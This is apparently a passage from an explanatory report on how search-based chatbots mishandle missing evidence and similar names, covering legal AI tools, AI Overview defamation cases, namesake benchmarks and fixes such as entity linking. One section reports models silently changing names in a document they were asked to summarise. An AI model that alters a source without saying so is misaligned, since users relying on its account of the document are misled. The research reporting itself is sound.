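*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), which proposes a way to train facts into a model, makes two objections to retrieval. One is that the facts stay outside the weights, so the model can't combine them freely with what it has already learned. This may be true of some tasks, but the models with search did fairly well on questions about 2024 that required combining facts.

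The other objection is more serious for similar names. A chatbot that searches only when its model predicts a need to often fails to search when the model has learned enough to produce a confident wrong answer. If the model treats "McClintick" as a spelling of "McClintock", the chatbot may describe the geneticist without searching. The systems in the comparisons above avoided this problem by searching for every question. A developer could make a chatbot search whenever a question contains a person's name, though this would slow its replies.

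### When the passages don't contain the answer

A search can fail in two ways. It may return a passage that contains wrong information or is about the wrong thing. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that the model can then quote the passage faithfully and still be wrong. Or the search may return a passage on the right subject that lacks the needed fact, such as a staff page for McClintick that doesn't give her birthday.

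*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stud​ies the second kind of failure. It calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a page that wrongly said McClintick had won a Nobel Prize would be sufficient for a question about her prizes.

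They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the passages, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. The passages were insufficient for 55 per cent of the questions in Musique, a standard question set, although it comes with its own supporting passages.

Search improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without search | Abstained with search |
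|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is welcome, because the models could answer more questions correctly. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

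The leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, so blocking all of those answers would remove many correct ones. In some cases the model had already learned the answer in training, and in others the passage supplied a missing step. Joren and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict errors from the model's confidence and whether the passages were sufficient. The system withholds an answer when the predicted risk is too high. Among the answers it still gave, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10 per cent. A developer can adjust the cut-off without retraining the model.

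### When the model overrules the document

A model can also receive a passage that clearly answers the question and still write something else. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with similar but wrong ones, such as changing Einstein to Bohr, and asked models to summarise the altered texts. The models sometimes put the original name back without saying so, which made the summary factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

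GPT-4o did this with 5.4 per cent of the altered names. The figure is low partly because its summaries left out 83 per cent of those names. It restored about a third of the names it mentioned in some form. Among names central to the text, it restored 20.5 per cent overall and about 43 per cent of those it mentioned.

The rate depends on how the replacement is chosen. In that version of the test, a program picked the word with the closest representation. When a language model instead chose a substitute of the same type and similar length, GPT-4o restored only about a tenth of the names it mentioned, perhaps because the substitutes looked less like mistakes. Larger models also restored names more often. In the first version, Llama 3.1 8B restored 4.8 per cent of the names, compared with 1.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, probably because the larger model had learned more of the original facts.

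Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved the rate. This is an easy precaution, though Li and colleagues did not test models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The corrections in this study made the text true. But if a model "corrected" McClintick to McClintock while summarising her staff page, the summary would be wrong even though the page was right. The study did not test rare names that resemble famous ones, so it is unclear how often this happens.

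### What happened with legal research tools

Companies have sold lawyers search-based chatbots as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; journal version 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions they had publicly registered beforehand.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. Incomplete answers include refusals and correct answers without citations. The last column is calculated from the others.

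| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | ≈21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | ≈44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | ≈46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did so partly because they answered fewer questions, and the answers they did give were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging about 350 words, which left more room for errors.

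Magesh and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the documents that each tool had retrieved. An error could have more than one cause:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misused the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
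| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant cases but described them incorrectly. In several examples, its answers gave the opposite of what the court had decided.

Some of the errors were mix-ups between similar names or terms. Lexis+ AI offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, when asked about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The researchers think the search matched "Luther" to the plaintiff's surname. The linked citation was real, so it would have satisfied the advertised promise. The same tool relied on a definition of "moral turpitude" when asked about the unrelated "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases.

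The companies disputed the results. The first version of the study tested only one product from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. This was Ask Practical Law AI, and Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports the objection that researchers had used it to research primary law, such as cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its main research tool but provided it after the first results came out. It replied to the updated study that its own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy and that the study's questions included types it rarely or never saw from customers. Magesh and colleagues had made the questions difficult on purpose and say that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. The company's figure may be right for its customers' questions, but outsiders can't check it without the test data.

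These products have since changed. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study doesn't cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. It also describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases, but some of its quotations were false and some of its arguments were misleading. This is the same kind of error that the study found, though one brief can't show how often it happens.

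In a later test, in October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 US legal questions to ChatGPT and three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four scored within four points of each other. Alexi reports that its tool was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 71 per cent for the lawyers in the test. This suggests that the technology had improved, but the questions and scoring differed from those in the earlier test, and the results didn't include Lexis or Westlaw. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published.

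### Training a model to use what the search finds

Fine-tuning can teach a model to handle retrieved passages better without making it memorise them. The best-known method is *RAFT* (2024), by Zhang, Patil and colleagues. Each training example contains a question, a useful passage $d^*$ and several distractors, which are passages that don't help. The model learns to write out its reasoning, quote the useful passage word for word and then answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss, which for one example is

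$$L = -\log p(\text{reasoning that quotes } d^*,\ \text{answer} \mid q, d^*, d_1, \dots, d_{k-1}) ,$$

where $q$ is the question and $d_1$ to $d_{k-1}$ are the distractors. This is the usual next-token loss, but the prompt already contains the fact that the model has to produce. The model can therefore lower the loss by learning to find and copy the right sentence, with less need to store the fact in its weights. That should also reduce the risk of interference, although the authors designed RAFT to improve answers and not to protect old knowledge.

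RAFT improved results on medical questions, questions that combine several facts, and programming tasks. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) applied it to a company-style collection of documents. The researchers split the documents into 1,040 passages, made one question from each, and paired each question with two distractors. They took about 300 of the passages from general documents to keep the model from becoming too specialised.

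The choice of distractors probably matters. An unrelated distractor, such as a page of parking rules, teaches a model little because it is easy to ignore. If a chatbot must answer questions about McClintick, a developer could use McClintock's biography as a distractor, so that the model has to distinguish the two names to choose the right passage.

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" when no passage helps is harder. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. In one version, it replaced only answers whose passages were insufficient. The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral could abstain more often only by giving fewer correct answers. TruthRL's results with retrieved documents suggest that reinforcement learning is more promising.

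### Choosing a method for each job

Search is the better choice for facts that change or that few people have written about, such as staff lists, prices and court rulings. A company can correct a page within minutes, and users can check the source. Fine-tuning is slower, works less well in most of these tests and has to be repeated whenever the facts change. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a small model that has to work without search, especially if the company can supply each fact in many wordings.

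Supervised fine-tuning suits style and format, such as short replies in a company's usual tone with a citation after each claim. The example answers should use facts that are in the prompt or that the model already knows, so that the model doesn't learn to guess. To teach a model when not to answer, a developer can use a three-outcome reward and include training questions for which the search found nothing useful.

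## Why do answers based on search still mix up people and companies?

In January 2026 someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24", a German publishing business, together with the German word for "scam". Above the usual links, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results. According to the summary, which began with "Yes", the business was known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. The model had mixed in information about other firms that had no connection with the publisher.

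The overview came from a search, but some of the pages were about the wrong companies, so searching for every question, as the systems in the previous section did, would not have prevented the mistake.

### The Munich publishers

Two publishing companies, a parent and its subsidiary, took Google to court. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms. The overview's first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, the German book trade association stated in an affidavit that there was no connection, and Google offered no substantial rebuttal.

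The published judgment blacks out most of the other firms' names, so it is unclear whether any of them resembled the publishers'. A later overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a "dubious" firm, so similar names may have contributed to the confusion.

German courts have usually held a search engine liable for other people's pages only if the search engine ignored a notice about an obvious violation. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that the Munich court instead held Google directly liable. The court reasoned that the overview had its own wording and structure and, above all, included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Without direct liability, the publishers might have had no remedy, since those claims appeared on no other website.

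Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. It also pointed to bad reviews of the publishers. The court replied that the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to doubt it. The reviews were about complaints over service and orders, not about tricking people into subscriptions.

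Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026 (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The company said in a statement quoted by Security Management that its overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", but the false connection in this case existed only in the overview.

At least two other German courts have considered AI Overviews. A note by the law firm SKW Schwarz, *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), reports that the main question before the Regional Court Berlin II was also when a platform must treat AI output as its own statement, though the facts were different. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because this one was not false.

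### A shared surname and a shared story

Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that the fiddler, Ashley MacIsaac, alleged that an AI Overview said he had been convicted of sexually assaulting a woman, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. News reports traced the criminal record to another man with the same surname. OECD's incident summary, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, says the error led to a concert being cancelled, though an AI system wrote that summary too. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in 2026, but the suit was discontinued in July, so no court has ruled on his allegations.

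James Keene's case involves two people with completely different names. Keene was serving a sentence for a marijuana conspiracy when the FBI sent him undercover to another prison to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene later wrote a memoir about it, which became the television series *Black Bird*.

Keene is suing Google in a US federal court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that Google said in May 2025 that he was serving life without parole, and later said the sentence was for murdering three women. It also alleges that an overview in June 2026 added that he was in Butner, North Carolina.

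Hall is serving a life sentence at the federal prison in Butner. Both the sentence and the place match the overview, so it probably attributed facts about Hall to Keene, who was sent to befriend him. Hall was convicted of kidnapping, and no court has convicted him of murder. But he is suspected of killing many women, and those suspicions could easily be misreported as convictions in a summary. This looks like confusion by association, because almost any long article about Keene will also discuss Hall.

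Keene also disputes statements that he was a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "drug-dealing kingpin". These seem to exaggerate his own past, so they are probably a different kind of error.

In September 2026 the court allowed the claim to proceed, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported. Google had argued that its overviews were starting points for research and carried a warning about mistakes, but whether the warning appeared is in dispute. To win, Keene must prove "actual malice", meaning Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He says he complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. He filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, and no court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

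### How separate pages become one story

A search program that ranks passages by how well they match the question does not necessarily check whether two of them are about the same person or company.

The search in the Munich case combined a company's name with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had itself suggested. Google does not publish exactly how it chooses pages for an overview, but a simplified example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the first number in each vector measures how closely a text matches the publisher's name, and the second how much it is about scams. The dot products with the question are then:

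| Text | Vector | Match with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (0.6, 0.8) | – |
| The publisher's home page | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| A warning about another firm's scam | (0, 1) | 0.8 |

The warning ranks higher although it does not mention the publisher. The model then receives a question about the publisher and a page about a scam, and the easiest way to answer is to connect the publisher to the scam.

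Search results can mix pages about people with the same or similar names. A search for Michael Jordan can return pages about both the basketball player and the professor, and a search for Barbara McClintick can return pages about Barbara McClintock if the search engine tolerates spelling mistakes.

Splitting documents into passages can add to the confusion. An article might introduce Hall in one paragraph and say in the next that "he is serving a life sentence". If a passage begins with the second paragraph, it leaves out Hall's name, and a model answering a question about Keene may well take "he" to mean Keene.

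The model receives all the passages together and has usually learned to write one coherent answer. The text may contain no sign that the passages describe different people, so the model can merge them into one. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation".

### Tests with several namesakes in the documents

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built *AmbigDocs* to test this situation. They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to find documents about different entities with the same name, then generated about 36,000 questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?". A complete answer distinguishes the different Michael Jordans and gives each one's education.

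The models tested often failed to do this. Some answers gave a correct fact without making clear which person it was about, while others merged facts about different people. An answer can also leave out one of the namesakes, which is less harmful than merging them but still misleading if the user meant the missing person.

Search results can also contain false or irrelevant pages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a test that combines these problems with ambiguous names. A model has to report every valid answer and leave out the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B did this on only 32.6 per cent of the questions.

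Two pages can disagree and both be right if they are about different people with the same name. For example, one may say that Michael Jordan studied in North Carolina and another that he studied in California. If two pages about the same person disagree, at least one is probably wrong. A model that always picks the majority answer will leave out the less famous namesake, and a model that always reports every answer will repeat misinformation. The model therefore needs to work out who each page is about before it can judge which pages are correct.

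Both tests used older models, so today's best models may well score higher. The low RAMDocs score also reflects how models handle false and irrelevant pages, so it is a poor estimate of how often they merge namesakes.

### Names from the Mongol world

The newer benchmark of Mongol-era names in *When Names Cross Scripts* tests whether models can tell that two mentions refer to different people. It contains 396 pairs of names, in several languages and scripts, covering 84 historical people. For 160 of the pairs, the researchers also wrote short descriptions based on historical sources. A model has to answer whether the names in each pair refer to the same person, or reply that it can't tell.

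The main comparison used 108 of these 160 pairs, half about one person and half about two. Each model received the names alone, the descriptions alone, and then both. The table gives the share of right answers, with "can't tell" counted as wrong.

| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4% | 87.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5% | 80.6% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6% | 92.6% | 99.1% |
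| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 94.4% | 88.0% |

The 108 pairs include the five mentioned earlier, in which two different people have identical names. Every model failed on all five when it saw only the names, either by merging the two people or by abstaining. Luna, Sol and Gemini gave no wrong definite answers on the full set of 316 test pairs, so they must have abstained on these five. That was sensible, since identical names can't show whether two people are the same. Qwen never abstained, so it must have merged all five pairs. Terra gave only four wrong definite answers in the whole test, so it merged at most four.

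Between 5 and 9 of the 25 failures were therefore false mergers. With the descriptions added, there were none.

Five pairs is a tiny sample, but the results for all 108 show the same pattern. The four commercial models could nearly always tell people apart when they had good descriptions and a direct question about identity. The AI Overview cases are harder because web pages are messier than descriptions written for a test, and because a user who asks about Keene's prison sentence does not ask the model whether each passage is about Keene.

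Qwen did slightly worse with names and descriptions than with descriptions alone. The overall difference could be due to chance, but all 13 errors treated two different people as one. In 10 of them, Qwen had correctly separated the two from the descriptions alone. In four cases it mentioned conflicting details in its explanation, such as different dates or roles, and still concluded that they were the same person. For this small model, a matching name sometimes outweighed the evidence against a match.

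The researchers also gave the models descriptions of the wrong people and told the models so. The three GPT-5.6 models abstained on most pairs. Gemini abstained on no more than 6.5 per cent and was correct about half the time, no better than guessing. So warning a model that its sources may be about someone else doesn't reliably stop it from using them.

### Deciding who each passage is about

One remedy is to sort the passages by entity before the model writes its answer. *Entity linking* does this by matching each mention of a name to an entry in a list of known entities. Each entry has a unique identifier, such as a company's registration number or a researcher's ORCID number, that stays the same however people write the name.

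A chatbot for McClintick's institute could work like this:

1. When the developer splits the documents into passages, a program labels each passage with the identifiers of the people it is about.
2. When a user asks about McClintick, the program finds the entries that the name could refer to.
3. If there is only one likely entry, the program keeps the passages with that identifier. If there are several, the chatbot asks who the user means.
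4. The model writes its answer from the remaining passages.

The identifiers help only if the labels are right. An obscure person may have no entry, and a poorly designed program will then pick the closest famous name. The program should therefore be able to report that no entry fits.

When there is no suitable list, a program can compare passages directly, as in the Mongol-era test. Historians and statisticians have long had to match people across censuses and parish registers, a task known as record linkage. A classic method, published by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969, adds up the evidence from each detail:

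$$\text{score} = \sum_{i\ \text{agrees}} \log_2 \frac{m_i}{u_i} \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{differs}} \log_2 \frac{1-m_i}{1-u_i} .$$

Here $m_i$ is the chance that detail $i$ matches if the two records are about the same person, and $u_i$ is the chance that it matches if they are about different people. A positive score is evidence that the records are about the same person, and a negative score is evidence that they are not.

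Suppose a search for Michael Jordan returns one passage about a basketball player born in 1963 and another about a professor born in 1956. With invented values for $m$ and $u$, the comparison looks like this:

| Detail | Result | $m$ | $u$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Agrees | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Year of birth | Differs | 0.95 | 0.02 | −4.3 |
| Occupation | Differs | 0.90 | 0.10 | −3.2 |
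| **Total** | | | | **−7.5** |

If the odds were even to begin with, they are now about 176 to 1 that these are different men. (The formula assumes that the details are independent, which is only roughly true.)

The name adds nothing to the score because the search has already selected passages with that name. Among passages chosen at random from the web, two different people would rarely share it. If $u$ were 0.00001, the matching name would add 16.6 to the score, and the total would favour a single person by about 560 to 1. A program that uses this value of $u$ after a search for the name counts the same evidence twice. Qwen's false mergers look like this mistake, although the test does not show what caused them.

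The Mongol-era test provides some evidence that sorting can work even without a large language model. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which only measures how similar two texts are, classified 86.1 per cent of the 108 pairs correctly using the descriptions. It classified 64.9 per cent of the larger set correctly using the names alone. A developer could use such a program to sort passages cheaply and send the doubtful cases to a better model. Hiding the names during this comparison might also prevent errors like Qwen's, but that needs testing on ordinary web pages.

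In Keene's case, the program would have to link each claim to a person, not just sort whole passages. A page about Keene will rightly mention Hall, so the whole page would carry both men's identifiers and the model could still mix them up. If each claim were linked separately, "he is serving a life sentence" would carry only Hall's identifier.

### Giving each namesake a separate answer

When a question is ambiguous and the chatbot can't ask who the user means, it can describe each person separately. Developers could prompt the model to list the people in the documents, with a distinguishing detail for each, and then answer under a separate heading for each person.

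Wang, Prasad and colleagues tested a more elaborate method called MADAM-RAG. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone, so it can't merge facts from several documents in its first answer. The copies then discuss their answers, and another model combines them, keeping answers about different entities and discarding those that seem false.

On AmbigDocs, this improved results by up to 11.4 points over strong search-based systems. But it requires running the model many more times per question, so using it for every search would be expensive. A developer could use it only when the passages seem to describe more than one entity.

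Separate answers also let a user see that there are two people. An overview that said one MacIsaac was a fiddler and another had a criminal record would have been longer but much less damaging. However, giving each document to its own copy of the model does not help when a single page discusses both people.

### Checking whom the source is about

A final check can compare each claim in the answer with the pages it came from. The Munich court said that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, and that the company had failed to make this check even after the publishers complained.

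A simple check would probably have caught the claims in that case, because no linked page connected the publishers with the other firms. It might have missed the error about MacIsaac, because a page about the other man would seem to support the claim if the check only looked for a MacIsaac convicted of sexual assault. Similarly, an article about Keene that describes Hall's imprisonment could wrongly pass a check on "serving a life sentence in Butner".

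FActScore, which missed the merged biography of the two Dick Hanleys, has this weakness too. A developer could borrow the idea behind D-FActScore and, before showing an answer to users, require that a source support both the claim and the identity of the person or company it is about:

| Claim in the answer | Does a source contain it? | Is the source's claim about the same entity? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
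| McClintick works on barley rust | Yes, her staff page | Yes | Keep it |
| McClintick won a Nobel Prize | Yes, a biography of McClintock | No | Remove it |
| McClintick and McClintock were colleagues | No | – | Remove it |

The check needs details beyond the name to establish identity. These could be a company's address, registration number or parent company, or a person's date of birth, occupation or employer. If the sources don't give enough detail to tell two people apart, the chatbot should leave the claim out, especially if it is about a crime.
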